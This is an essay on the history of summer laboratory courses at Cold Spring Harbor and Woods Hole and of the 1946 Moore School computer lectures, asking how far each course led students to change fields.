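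Sherman was serious about the teaching but kept the mood light. In *Fred Sherman, Major Contributor to Modern Genetics* (University of Rochester Medical Center, 2013), Fink recalled him greeting students in ragged shorts and leading them into the laboratory in a mock ballet. Fink also remembered him "constantly inventing inexpensive gadgets" to replace costly equipment. The gadgets probably made it easier for students to continue the work at home.

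### How many students took up yeast

Mark Dumont, a colleague of Sherman's at Rochester, said that almost everyone in yeast genetics had taken the course at one time or another. That can hardly be true of the whole field. If the early classes also had about 16 students, Sherman and Fink would have taught only about 270 people in 17 summers, and Liebman and Haber write that virtually all research centres now use budding yeast. Even if Dumont were right, his remark would not show how many of the students became yeast geneticists.

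The best-known student was Randy Schekman, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. He had done his doctoral research on how phages copy their DNA. Liebman and Haber say that the course introduced him to yeast. He later used yeast mutants to find out how cells transport proteins. His move from phages to yeast is a good example of changing fields, but it is little evidence of what the rest of his class did.

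Michael Breitenbach, a biochemist in Austria, learned yeast genetics by combining courses with visits to two other scientists and his own laboratory work. His obituary, *Aging research has lost a brilliant investigator*, describes this as common in his generation.

Yeast research was also growing for other reasons. In the preface to a Cold Spring Harbor monograph on yeast, Strathern, Jones and Broach recalled the excitement at the laboratory's 1979 yeast meeting about combining new molecular methods with yeast genetics. A scientist who took the course in the late 1970s might well have moved to yeast without it.

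The teachers may have had a more lasting influence on how yeast workers behaved. Sherman encouraged people to share strains, ideas and chemicals. He spent hours each week helping colleagues by telephone, and former students could call him when they got stuck. Shared strains also gave yeast workers standard material, as the phage treaty had done for an earlier generation of phage workers.

### Advanced Bacterial Genetics

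Many of the new molecular methods came from work on bacteria, and Cold Spring Harbor taught them in its Advanced Bacterial Genetics course. Sherman took it as a student in 1978, when he had already been teaching the yeast course for several years. Yeast researchers needed these methods because they usually copied yeast genes in *E. coli*.

Students learned to identify, map and copy genes from microbes, according to *Recipes for recombining DNA* (Creager, 2020), a history of gene cloning manuals. To clone a gene, or copy it, an experimenter cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, which recognises a particular short sequence, and joins one of the pieces to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. The experimenter then puts the plasmid into bacteria. If the plasmid carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, treating the bacteria with that antibiotic kills any that did not take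 up the plasmid. The survivors copy the inserted gene each time they divide.

The laboratory's bacterial genetics courses produced a series of manuals. Jeffrey Miller published *Experiments in Molecular Genetics* in 1972, and Ronald Davis, Botstein and John Roth published *Advanced Bacterial Genetics: A Manual for Genetic Engineering* in 1980. Another manual, on joining genes, appeared in 1984. These books spread the methods far beyond the classroom, but it is harder to know what the students did with the methods.

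### The cloning course of 1980

Cloning a human or mouse gene was much harder than cloning one from bacteria, because the experimenter had to find it among far more DNA. One solution was to make a *library*, a large collection of phages each carrying a different fragment of the organism's DNA.

If each fragment contains a proportion *f* of the genome, the chance that a particular piece of DNA is missing from *n* random fragments is

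(1 − *f*)ⁿ

A library of 17,000-base-pair fragments needs about 3,300 phages for yeast, and about 800,000 for humans, to have a 99% chance of containing a given piece of DNA.

To find the right phage, the experimenter spreads the library on bacteria, lets plaques form, and presses a filter onto the dish to pick up some DNA from each plaque. A radioactive piece of matching DNA then sticks to the right spot. Shirley Tilghman and David Tiemeier picked out tens of thousands of plaques this way at the US National Institutes of Health while cloning a mouse gene in 1977. Safety rules required them to work in protective clothing in a special containment laboratory, and Tilghman told Creager that "it was ugly".

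The National Institutes of Health began to relax these rules in 1978, and ordinary laboratories could then do most of the work. Many biologists wanted to learn the methods, and in 1979 the University of California, Davis, started a ten-week course that may have been the first to teach them.

Nancy Hopkins was teaching a course on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor that year. It had relatively few students because most academic centres already had people who knew the techniques. She argued that the laboratory should offer a course on cloning genes from higher organisms, taught by Tom Maniatis of Caltech, whose group led the field. Maniatis agreed and brought Ed Fritsch, a researcher in his laboratory.

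The course received 172 applications for 16 places in 1980, making it the laboratory's most popular course up to then. It lasted three weeks and included 21 lectures, about half at nine in the morning and the rest at eight in the evening. Students worked at the bench during the day.

Helen Donis-Keller, one of the assistants, said the experiments were a lot of trouble even for the instructors. The night before the first class, a piece of equipment caught fire and filled the teaching laboratory with smoke, and the staff stayed late to clean up.

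Two students used the training to add a powerful method to research they had already begun, so neither changed fields. Robert Waterston was already studying the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and he went on to help map its genome and lead part of the Human Genome Project. Gert-Jan van Ommen was rejected in 1980 and admitted the next year. He brought DNA from a goat with an inherited thyroid disease and cloned the gene he wanted.

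Van Ommen's case also makes it harder to use rejected applicants as a comparison group, because some of them attend later or learn from people who did. After the course, he wrote a long report on the techniques and sent it to molecular biologists throughout the Netherlands.

### Turning the course into a manual

Watson wanted to publish the methods for a wider audience. Maniatis was busy and agreed only if he got substantial help, so Watson recruited Joe Sambrook, a virologist at the laboratory who had never taught the course. Maniatis, Fritsch and Sambrook published *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual* in July 1982.

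Fritsch had already done much of the preparation. For the 1980 class he had collected all the chemicals and supplies and adapted procedures from Maniatis's laboratory and from published papers. He and Maniatis had started writing the book by the time they taught the second class in 1981. The three men said in their preface that their main job had been to compile, check and clarify procedures, and that they had invented very few.

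The manual had 545 pages and a plastic binding that let it lie flat on a bench. Its drawings showed where to put the hands when pouring a gel, a slab of jelly used to separate pieces of DNA by size. It also included plans for building the equipment, brand names for supplies, and advice on saving expensive enzymes. Each chapter explained enough of the biology for users to work out why an experiment had failed.

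The laboratory had orders for more than 5,000 copies of the manual by its publication date. In 1983 the laboratory sold 37,337 copies, more than all its other books combined, and total sales across later editions passed 200,000. The laboratory attributed the early success to university courses, but Creager shows that working biologists also bought the manual in large numbers. Nick Hopwood, a historian who had earlier worked in developmental biology, remembered it as one of only two books that always stayed on his bench.

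The manual could replace the course for people who already had good laboratory skills and only needed reliable instructions. This probably included many of the 156 people the instructors had turned away in 1980. At 16 students a year, the course would have taken more than 2,300 summers to reach as many people as bought the book in 1983. The manual therefore did far more than the course to spread gene cloning.

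The course made the manual much easier to write, because the teachers had to get dozens of procedures working for people who had never done them before. Fritsch taught the course again in the summer the book came out, so the laboratory evidently thought it was still needed.

Users also had to adapt the book. Donis-Keller later ran a laboratory of about 40 people and wrote a manual for them modelled on *Molecular Cloning*. The laboratory tested published procedures before adopting them, because the best amount of a chemical might differ from the published amount. A group with an experienced cloner could do this fairly easily, but a beginner working alone might not know whether the recipe, the chemicals or their own technique was at fault when a procedure failed.

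The manual also went out of date more easily than a course, which teachers can change every summer. The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA in a test tube, arrived in 1985 and changed how people cloned genes, but the second edition did not appear until 1989.

### Synthetic biology since 2013

The synthetic biology course, which started in 2013, has to keep up with another fast-moving field. Synthetic biologists design and build genetic systems, such as bacteria that respond to light or produce a useful chemical. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor*, written by instructors from the course, describes how the course works.

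The course lasts two weeks and takes 16 students. In the first week, students attend one-day classes on basic techniques. In the second, they work in small groups on two three-day projects that instructors and teaching assistants bring from their own laboratories. This lets the instructors introduce new methods quickly. For example, they added CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen sequence, in 2014, the course's second year.

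Many experiments use a mixture of cell contents that can make proteins without living cells. Results arrive in hours rather than days, so students can correct a mistake and try again the same week.

In one exercise, students receive a plasmid with a gene for a fluorescent protein. They may design up to five short pieces of DNA and have three or four days to make the brightest *E. coli* they can. The point is to choose a strategy, so a written procedure would be of limited use.

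Some of the projects have led to publications. Work from the first summer contributed to a paper on how fast networks of RNA molecules respond, and a 2015 student later helped turn a project topic into a test for contaminated water.

The review also gives career information for 143 former students from 2013 to 2023, which its authors collected from LinkedIn and institutional websites:

| New position after the course | Former students |
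|---|---|
| Industrial biotechnology | 43 |
| Postdoctoral fellowship | 17 |
| University faculty | 16 |
| PhD programme | 3 |

Most former students stayed in or moved to jobs related to synthetic biology. These figures are more useful than the recollections about the yeast course because they cover whole classes instead of only famous graduates. But they are weak evidence of the training's effect, because most participants (58%) were PhD students, who would soon have been looking for new jobs anyway, and 19% already had a background in synthetic biology.

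The instructors also prefer applicants whose careers are well under way, and say they want to support people already moving towards the field. They acknowledge that former students may have stayed in the field because they were interested before they came. They still suggest that the course makes people more competitive for selective posts, but the review gives no figures for rejected applicants.

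## Bench courses at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole

The Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL), on Cape Cod, gave its first laboratory course in 1888, more than half a century before the phage course. According to CAI's *History of Woods Hole Science Institutions Intertwined Since Beginnings* (2013), an article from the local public radio station, the MBL started as a science school for high-school teachers and became a "summer camp" for research and education. Cold Spring Harbor runs similar courses, but Woods Hole built much of its teaching on sea animals, some of which have unusually large cells.

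### A summer colony

Researchers from many universities move to Woods Hole for the summer and do their own work near the teaching laboratories. The first director, Charles Whitman, wrote that, other things being equal, "the investigator is always the best instructor". *The Global Challenge in Neuroscience Education and Training* (Nishi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2016) quotes him in its account of the laboratory's neuroscience courses, which still rely on visiting researchers. In the longer courses, a new group of teachers arrives every two weeks. They have no committee meetings to attend, several courses run at once, and there is a guest lecture nearly every evening.

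Manufacturers lend much of the equipment that the courses and researchers use. The equipment on loan in the summer of 2016 was worth $23 million. Nishi and colleagues think no single university could match either the equipment or the teaching staff.

*Woods Hole Marine Biological Laboratory* (2018) notes that many students come back. Richard Kramer first came as an undergraduate in 1977, returned over many years as a teacher and research fellow, and now co-directs a course on vision. In Marine Biological Laboratory's *New Visual Neuroscience Course Upholds a Bright History at MBL*, he says he got job interviews he would not otherwise have had through people he met at the laboratory, who had eaten with him and spent whole days with him at the same equipment.

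### The squid giant axon

An axon is the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. Most human axons are less than 0.02 millimetres thick, but the largest axon of the squid caught off Woods Hole can be half a millimetre across, wide enough for an experimenter to slide a wire down the inside. Squid do badly in tanks, so scientists who wanted to work on them had good reason to spend the summer by the sea.

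Kenneth Cole, the physiologist Benzer had consulted about nerve impulses, worked on squid at Woods Hole. In the late 1940s he helped develop the *voltage clamp*. Normally a change in an axon's voltage opens channels in its membrane, and the current through them changes the voltage again, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In a voltage clamp, an amplifier supplies the current needed to hold the voltage steady. The experimenter measures that current to learn how much is crossing the membrane at that voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the method in Plymouth, England, to explain the nerve impulse, and shared the 1963 Nobel Prize for the work.

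Some of the theory is easy for a physicist or chemist. Potassium is more concentrated inside the axon than outside, so it leaks out and leaves the inside negative, until the electrical pull balances the leak. At about 20°C the balance comes at

58 × log₁₀(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside) millivolts

In squid, the potassium concentration is typically 20 units outside the axon and 400 inside, which gives −75 millivolts. Sodium is about 440 outside and 50 inside, which gives +55 millivolts. At rest the voltage is close to the potassium value. During an impulse the membrane briefly lets sodium in, and the voltage moves towards the sodium value. The axon is so large that an experimenter can squeeze out its contents, refill it with a different solution and check the prediction.

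Other local animals had different advantages. In his autobiography, the vision researcher John Dowling describes coming to Woods Hole in 1967 and using horseshoe crabs to learn how to record from inside a nerve cell. He later studied skates for nearly a decade of summers because their eyes have rods, the cells for dim light, but no cones. By the mid-1990s he had moved to zebrafish and kept about 30,000 of them at Harvard, so he could no longer justify a summer laboratory at Woods Hole, though he continued to teach there.

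The teaching has also moved away from marine animals. The 1888 zoology course became Neural Systems & Behavior in 1978, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Course History*. Its students now record from inside a cell on their first evening and spend two weeks on each of four animals or nerve circuits. Recent choices have included mice, songbirds, fruit flies and leeches.

### The Physiology course in the early 1960s

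Jacques Loeb founded the Physiology course in the 1890s. James Spudich, who wrote the memoir *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 there while finishing a chemistry degree at the University of Illinois.

Each instructor brought a method. Ken van Holde taught students to infer the size and shape of protein molecules from their physical properties. Phil Hartman and Ed Adelberg taught them to isolate mutant bacteria, find out which nutrients the mutants needed, and move genes between strains. Shinya Inoué was developing new kinds of light microscopy to watch cells divide. The biochemist Andrew Szent-Györgyi introduced Spudich to muscle. The 1963 list includes 31 students and 21 instructors and assistant instructors, Spudich among them.

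Few university departments could have offered such a mixture. Spudich went on to do a doctorate in biochemistry at Stanford, where the department focused so heavily on purifying proteins that it did not own a microscope. He had to borrow one from the geneticists to look at his bacteria.

He credits Woods Hole with his decision to train further in genetics and then in structural biology, when most of his contemporaries spent one more year in the field they already knew. He chose a muscle laboratory in Cambridge, England, because of Szent-Györgyi. In 1971 he set up his own laboratory with a grant to study bacterial spores, another subject he had encountered at Woods Hole, but he spent the money studying myosin, the protein that makes muscles contract.

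However, Spudich had begun to leave pure chemistry before he took the course. As an undergraduate he had studied how living things produce light, work that led to three papers. His supervisor, Woody Hastings, also directed the Physiology course and would probably have steered him towards biology without it. The course is a more convincing explanation for his interest in muscle, but he did not take up muscle research professionally until about seven years later, so a survey in 1965 would have missed that change.

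### Physiology since 2004

The course had long admitted some physicists, engineers and mathematicians. In 2004 the directors began choosing about half of its roughly 28 students from cell biology and half from the physical sciences and computing. Vale, DeRisi and colleagues describe the result in *Interdisciplinary Graduate Training in Teaching Labs* (2012).

The course took about 14 hours a day, six days a week, for seven weeks. That comes to nearly 600 hours, or about 15 ordinary working weeks.

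The first six days were a "boot camp" of three two-day classes in biochemistry, light microscopy and programming. Computer scientists dissected squid optic lobes and purified proteins, while biologists wrote simple programs to find structures in pictures of cells. Vale and colleagues accept that nobody becomes expert in two days, but they wanted students to see what an unfamiliar method was good for and be willing to try it later.

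For the rest of the course, students did three research projects, each with 11 days of work and a day of presentations. The teachers brought ideas they had usually not yet tested in their own laboratories, and prepared many of the materials in advance. Two to four students with different backgrounds worked on each project and could take it in a new direction. Since nobody knew the answer, the students had to decide for themselves what to measure and what to do when an experiment failed.

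Vale and colleagues think fear of looking ignorant keeps many scientists out of new fields. The teachers tried to reduce this fear by learning new methods in front of the students, who watched them fumble with a microscope or a program. This probably matters more to an established physicist than to a first-year graduate student, who is used to being a beginner.

Between 2005 and 2012, 23 research papers and 59 conference abstracts mentioned the course. Of 176 students polled, 78 (44%) said they had continued to work on a question or experiment they first encountered there. The article gives no response rate, and the 44% could include both a biologist who kept up one side project and a physicist who moved into cell biology. Vale and colleagues say that no one has yet rigorously evaluated the effect on careers.

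A physicist who learns to talk to biologists, and then works with them from a physics department, has gained what the course offers, so it may not be designed to make people switch fields. The University of California, San Francisco, and Caltech have copied parts of it for their own students. Vale and colleagues think other universities could do the same if they set aside a few weeks for a single course, instead of running several at once.

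### The Neurobiology course

Dowling was at Johns Hopkins University when a colleague told him that the MBL wanted a course in neurobiology. Stephen Kuffler had taught laboratory classes on the nervous system there in 1963, but Dowling knew little about the place, so he spent the summer of 1967 there. He and Michael Bennett of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine started the course in 1970 and ran it for five years before handing it on. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Neurobiology Course Celebrates 50 Years of Science* (2022) gives 1971 as the first year, but Dowling's date is more likely right, since he taught the course and another of the laboratory's pages also gives 1970.

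An undated description from the Technical University of Munich's *Neurobiology Course at Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL)* puts the limit at 14 students. In 2016 the course lasted eight weeks and had four sections:

| Section | What students did |
|---|---|
| Genomics | Measured which genes were active in cells, and analysed the data |
| Electrophysiology | Started with circuits and amplifiers, then recorded from ion channels and synapses |
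| Imaging | Learned optics, then built and used advanced microscopes |
| Cell biology | Did short research projects with the methods from the other sections |

Students designed each experiment with the teachers and never worked through written exercises. All the experiments were new. By 2026 the course had shrunk to six weeks. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Neurobiology* describes it as an "on-ramp" into neuroscience for scientists from other fields. The laboratory's new course on vision, by contrast, selects people who have already shown an interest in the subject, so if most of its students later work on vision, that will be poor evidence that the course led them to it.

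Nishi and colleagues point out that the equipment lets students try methods they may not have access to at home, but those are also the methods they are most likely to lose access to afterwards. A phage worker needed little more than dishes and an incubator to continue. Someone from a physics department that will never buy the microscope they learned to use has to find a new laboratory or give up the method.

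### From black holes to the 1978 course

Terry Sejnowski was a theoretical physicist before he became a leading computational neuroscientist. The Scientist's *Physics Meets the Brain* traces his interest in the brain to the week-long qualifying exam for his doctorate in the 1970s. He needed a break from cramming physics, and that summer he began to read about the brain. He found that neuroscientists could not answer basic questions, such as how the brain stores memories. In 1978 he took a summer neurobiology course at Woods Hole, and The Scientist dates his full switch from theoretical physics to experimental neuroscience to that summer.

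But he had already left his first field. At Princeton he worked on black holes and gravitational waves, and he expected to wait 40 years for instruments that could detect them. According to Case Western Reserve University's *A Pioneering Mind*, he turned to neuroscience while still at Princeton and found a new adviser, John Hopfield, another physicist interested in the brain. One attraction was that "you could study it with your own hands in your own lab". The course probably helped him move from theory to experiment, but it did not give him the idea of studying the brain. He went on to work in Kuffler's department at Harvard.

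A physical scientist could also learn the methods by joining a laboratory. In the 1960s Frank Werblin, who had trained as an electrical engineer, asked Dowling whether he could build a theoretical model of the retina. Dowling told him nobody knew enough about the cells' electrical responses and suggested he record them. Werblin did so for his doctorate, using a salamander with large retinal cells, and published the results in 1969, before the Neurobiology course began. The doctorate gave him years to learn the technique, but he had to commit to the new field at the start.

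### Methods in Computational Neuroscience

James Bower and Christof Koch of Caltech started a four-week course in computational neuroscience in 1988. Students attended lectures and built computer models of nerve cells. *Training in Methods in Computational Neuroscience* (Bower and Koch, 1992) reports that 37 people applied that year and 23 got in. That is a far higher proportion than the one in eleven who got into the gene-cloning course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1980. Only five of the 23 came from departments of physics, mathematics or electrical engineering. Most of the others were already in biology, medicine or neuroscience.

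The course had 28 workstations, so each student had one. A teaching assistant was in the computer room from noon to midnight. Tutorials covered linear algebra, probability and information theory as well as the software.

To model a nerve cell, a student divides it into short compartments and treats each one as a small electrical circuit. The basic equation for a compartment is the one that Hodgkin and Huxley worked out for the squid axon:

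*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L(*V* − *E*_L)

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current coming in from a neighbouring compartment or an electrode. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each *E* is the voltage at which that current stops (−75 millivolts for potassium), and each *g* is the maximum conductance, a measure of how easily the current can flow. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels are open. They change with the voltage, which is how the model produces an impulse.

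Some students relied on squid data without working on squid themselves. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Student Project Descriptions* (1989) includes a model of light-sensitive cells in the horseshoe crab that used squid values for two of its channels. Another student modelled the escape swimming of a sea slug. In a network of five model neurons, the swimming pattern ended more smoothly than in a network of three, and it matched recordings from real slugs more closely.

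Not all of the 1992 projects went so well, and the students reported on them frankly. Four weeks was not always long enough for them to learn what they found they lacked. Adelle Coster, a graduate student in electrical engineering from Australia, admitted that she had arrived with unrealistic expectations. She wanted to study energy in networks of neurons but did not know enough about real nervous systems, so she mostly explored what the software could do. She still called the course a great introduction to neuroscience. Alberto Herrera-Becerra, an electrical engineer from Mexico, understood the mathematics and got results on the squid equations, but he could not see the equations in the software and found its language hard to learn.

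Bower had developed the main program, GENESIS. After complaints in 1991, the directors added a rival program, NEURON, but only two students used it for their projects. David Tank and David Kleinfeld of Bell Laboratories then took over and planned to support several programs in 1993 without favouring any. People who teach a course for decades tend to teach their own tools, and a change of directors can correct this bias.

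The course kept rotating its directors, changing them every five years until at least 2013, according to the Fairhall Lab, whose head was one of them. Mark Goldman, a student in 1997, became a director in 2013. Rotation also spreads ideas to other places. Koch and two of the 1992 lecturers, Sejnowski and Rodney Douglas, soon helped to start the Telluride workshop.

### What former students reported

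Nishi and colleagues report the results of a 2016 survey of former students of the MBL's longer research courses, which received 612 replies, a response rate of 56%. Of those who replied, 99% called the experience transformative or highly worthwhile, and 95% agreed that it had helped build their confidence in learning new techniques.

About 480 people did not reply. If none of them had thought the course highly worthwhile, the share who did would fall from 99% to about 55%, though the true figure is probably much closer to 99%. Former students clearly liked the courses, but the published results do not include how many changed fields, and a student who liked the course may have gone straight back to the same research. Nishi, the first author, also worked in the MBL's education division.

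According to the article, the courses include postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors every year who are moving into experimental neuroscience from mathematics, physics, computing and engineering, but it does not give a number.

### Who pays

Fees have risen a good deal. The computational course cost $1,500 in 1993, including room and board. By 2011 it cost $1,750 without them, and the main summer courses cost $4,875, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *2011 Course Tuition and Financial Assistance*. The laboratory's *Financial and Course Support* page for Physiology now lists $8,035 for tuition and $4,410 for room and board, or $12,445 altogether. Neurobiology costs $105 less. Every Physiology student who asked for financial aid in 2026 received some, and aid from the laboratory typically covers 50–100% of a student's need.

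The fees cover only part of the cost. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded Neurobiology $268,040 in the 2020 fiscal year, according to NIH's *Neurobiology Summer Course* (2020). That would be about $19,000 a student for a class of 14. NIH's *Training in Methods of Computational Neuroscience (MCN)* (2020) lists $213,596 for the computational course, or about $8,900 a student for a class of 24. Private foundations and companies also contribute, and none of these sums includes the value of the borrowed equipment.

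In 2011 the MBL expected to share the cost with the student and the student's home institution. This arrangement works well for a biologist who will bring a useful technique back to the department, but a physics department has less reason to pay for training that helps someone move to another field.

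## The Moore School Lectures of 1946

In the summer of 1946, the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering ran an eight-week course in Philadelphia on designing electronic computers. The students attended 48 lectures but did not build anything. According to History of Information's *The Moore School Lectures Inspire the Construction of Early Stored-Program Computers*, the course led nearly all later computer builders to adopt the same basic design. If so, a course can change a field without practical work.

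### What the ENIAC could not do

During the war the Moore School built the ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) for the US Army, which needed tables for aiming its guns. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate a 60-second trajectory. The ENIAC took 30 seconds, according to APS News' *August 1946* (2002). It used about 18,000 vacuum tubes as fast switches.

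The ENIAC's designers, the physicist John Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert, knew its main faults well before they finished it, but they had to freeze the design to get it built. Winegrad and Akera report in *A Short History of the Second American Revolution* that its fast memory could hold only 20 numbers. It also could not store a program, so operators had to set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches by hand, which took a long time.

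The machine they planned next, the EDVAC (Electronic Discrete Variable Automatic Computer), would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, which is the *stored-program* idea. Operators could change the problem by feeding in a new list of instructions, and the machine could fetch an instruction as quickly as a number.

The machine could also alter its own instructions, because it stored them as numbers. Suppose a program has to add up the hundred numbers in memory locations 201 to 300. The programmer can write a few instructions instead of a hundred. One adds the number in location 201 to a running total. A second changes the 201 in the first instruction to 202, and a third sends the machine back to the first instruction unless it has reached the end of the list.

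All this needed a much larger memory. Eckert proposed using tubes of mercury, which radar engineers already used to delay signals. A crystal at one end of the tube turns an electrical pulse into a sound wave, and a crystal at the other end turns it back. A circuit then cleans up the pulse and sends it through the tube again. Sound takes about a thousandth of a second to travel a metre and a half through mercury, so one tube can hold hundreds of pulses, with a pulse standing for 1 and a gap for 0. But the machine has to wait for the number it needs to reach the end of the tube.

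The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the team, set out the design in a report in June 1945. In *Computers Then and Now*, Maurice Wilkes (1967) recalled that some influential people thought its mercury memory would be unreliable and that mixing instructions with numbers was "going against nature".

### Eight weeks in Philadelphia

The army made the ENIAC public in February 1946. Engineers around the world wanted to know how it worked and how to build something like it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making the Case*. The Moore School began planning the course less than two months before it opened, and charged the army and navy about $8,600 for it, or a little over $300 a student. Eckert and Mauchly had left in March after a dispute over patents and started a company, but the school paid them $1,200 each to come back and lecture.

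The University of Manchester's *Moore School Computer Course 1946* lists 48 lectures. Eckert gave or shared 11 of them, and Mauchly and the mathematician Herman Goldstine gave six each. Eight lectures dealt with numerical methods for solving equations. Others covered circuits for adding and multiplying, magnetic recording, and ways to catch errors. In the last two weeks, the lecturers described plans for complete machines that nobody had yet built. Students usually had one lecture in the morning, and they spent the afternoons in informal seminars.

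Sources give either August 30 or August 31 as the date the course closed. The last lecture was probably on the 30th, a Friday, because the school held lectures only on weekdays.

The school invited 28 students, all experienced engineers or mathematicians, from 20 organisations. Twelve came from army or navy establishments and six from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Claude Shannon came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, and two students came from England. A few others turned up without an invitation.

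Most of the students expected to hear about the ENIAC. The organisers had left it out because they considered its design out of date, but it was the only electronic digital computer in operation, and the students petitioned to see it. The staff gave in and added several lectures on it between August 15 and August 21, which were the closest the course came to practical work.

### Who built the machines

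Several of the first stored-program computers were built at organisations that had sent someone to the Moore School lectures, though not always by the person who attended.

| Machine | Built for | First worked | Main builders | Did they attend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baby" | University of Manchester | June 1948 | Freddie Williams, Tom Kilburn | No |
| EDSAC | University of Cambridge | May 1949 | Maurice Wilkes | Yes, the final weeks |
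| SEAC | National Bureau of Standards, Washington | 1950 | Samuel Alexander | Yes |
| SWAC | National Bureau of Standards, Los Angeles | 1950 | Harry Huskey | No |
| Atlas | US Navy codebreakers | End of 1950 | Engineering Research Associates | No, but a codebreaker did |
| Whirlwind | MIT | 1951 | Jay Forrester, Robert Everett | Yes, some lectures |

The SEAC is a fairly straightforward case. Alexander was an electronics engineer at the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, and took the course with two colleagues. His machine used mercury tubes, as Eckert had proposed. But the Bureau was already interested in computers, since one of its mathematicians, John Curtiss, lectured on the government's need for them.

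The course deserves much less credit for the SWAC. Huskey had worked on the ENIAC, so he did not need the lectures to learn about the Moore School's ideas, and the SWAC used the type of memory that Williams and Kilburn had developed at Manchester.

Forrester and Everett were engineers in an MIT laboratory for automatic control systems, working on a flight simulator. By early 1946 they had decided to base it on a digital computer, partly at the urging of Perry Crawford, who later lectured at the Moore School. Everett had an official place on the course and shared it with colleagues. Forrester also came to some lectures, apparently without an invitation. The lectures may have helped them with the design, but they had already made the main decision.

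### The navy codebreakers

The best evidence that the lectures changed anyone's plans comes from OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking office. According to Burke's *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document*, at the end of 1945 the office expected several million dollars for new machines and had a list of what to build. The list did not include a general-purpose computer, because the office's engineers thought they had to wire each codebreaking method into a machine.

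Howard Campaigne, the office's technical leader, then sent James Pendergrass to Philadelphia. Pendergrass was a young physicist whom the navy had drafted into codebreaking. He came back convinced that one programmable machine could do most of the office's work, and he wrote a long report to prove it. He estimated that a computer would take seven minutes to run a standard problem on the German Enigma cipher. The Bombe, the navy's special-purpose wartime machine, took 20 minutes plus setup time.

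The navy had its computer, Atlas, working by the end of 1950. The hardware cost about $950,000, more than 20 times as much as a Bombe. The army's codebreakers also took up Pendergrass's proposal and had their own machine by 1952.

Burke describes the office's plans both before and after the course, so his account gives a better idea of what would have happened without it than most stories about famous students do. The course still may not have made the difference, because the head of the office, Joseph Wenger, was getting to know von Neumann at about the same time and might have heard the same idea from him a little later. Pendergrass also did not build Atlas. The navy gave that job to a company founded by engineers who had built its wartime machines, so they already knew how to make complicated electronics work.

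### Did the course lead Wilkes to build the EDSAC?

Wilkes is the course's best-known student, but its effect on him is harder to establish because he had moved from radio physics into computing before he went to Philadelphia. He had built radio transmitters at school, studied the upper atmosphere with radio pulses before the war, and worked on radar during it. He had been on the staff of Cambridge's Mathematical Laboratory since 1937 and took charge of it in 1945, with instructions to develop new methods and equipment for computing.

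In May 1946 a visitor lent Wilkes von Neumann's report for one night. He "recognized this at once as the real thing", according to IEEE Computer Society's *Maurice Vincent Wilkes*, and never seriously doubted afterwards how computers would develop. The invitation to the course came a few weeks later.

Wilkes had trouble getting a place on a ship and did not arrive until mid-August. By then the school had given about 40 of the 48 lectures, though he was in time for the extra ones on the ENIAC. He decided that he had not missed much that was important, according to The Independent's *Maurice Wilkes*. He may well have been right, because the lecturers assumed that students knew the EDVAC reports, as the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Course* notes.

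Yet Wilkes gave the course a great deal of credit. In his 1967 lecture he called the invitation an event "of first importance" in his life, and he told Hally, in *76392 Maurice Wilkes Interview*, that he "got the full message" despite arriving so late. Computer History Museum's *EDSAC* says the report and the lectures both inspired him to build a computer.

He probably gained most from the people he met on the trip. He talked to Eckert and Mauchly about the future of computing, and visited Goldstine and the computing groups at Harvard and MIT. On the ship home he began to sketch a machine of his own. Although the American projects were enormous, he was beginning to realise that he could start with the money and staff he had, which would have been difficult to learn from a report.

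Wilkes did not bring home a design to copy. He told Hally that he doubted a detailed design for the EDVAC existed anywhere except in Eckert's head. Like the planned EDVAC, the EDSAC used mercury tubes and handled the digits of a number one after another, but he said everything else was different. For example, each EDSAC instruction referred to one memory location, compared with three in the EDVAC.

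The most important engineering data came from England, where Thomas Gold, who had worked on mercury tubes for radar, told Wilkes how to make one. Wilkes followed his instructions, and when the tube worked, he built a whole set to the same essential dimensions. The finished machine had 32 tubes, each holding 576 binary digits in 32 words of 18 digits.

Wilkes had missed most of the lectures, but his EDSAC ran on May 6, 1949 (the IEEE Computer Society gives June), about two years before the Moore School finished the EDVAC in 1951. It helped that he wanted a machine that was good enough to use, and did not try to get the most out of the technology. He also said the war had taught him how to get things done quickly. He would very probably have built a stored-program computer without the course, but he might have started later and with less confidence.

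### Manchester's own route

The first stored-program computer to run was at Manchester, and its main builders, the radar engineers Williams and Kilburn, had not taken the course. The mathematician Max Newman had a grant for a computer by August 1946 and sent another mathematician to Philadelphia. University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures and a Digest of the Final Lectures* names I. J. Good as the person he sent, but the class list has David Rees instead.

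Williams had visited the Moore School shortly before the course but did not stay for it. The National Physical Laboratory, near London, wanted him to help build a computer with a mercury memory. He turned the offer down because he preferred to store numbers on a cathode-ray tube, the kind of screen he knew from radar. The tube's electron beam leaves small patches of electric charge on the screen to represent digits. The charge soon leaks away, so the machine has to keep reading and rewriting the patches. But the beam can go directly to any patch, so the machine doesn't have to wait for a number to come round, as it does with a mercury memory.

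Wilkes told Hally that Kilburn saw the only proper way to test a computer memory was to run it in a computer. So Kilburn and his colleagues built a very small one, known as the Baby, which worked in June 1948, 11 months before the EDSAC.

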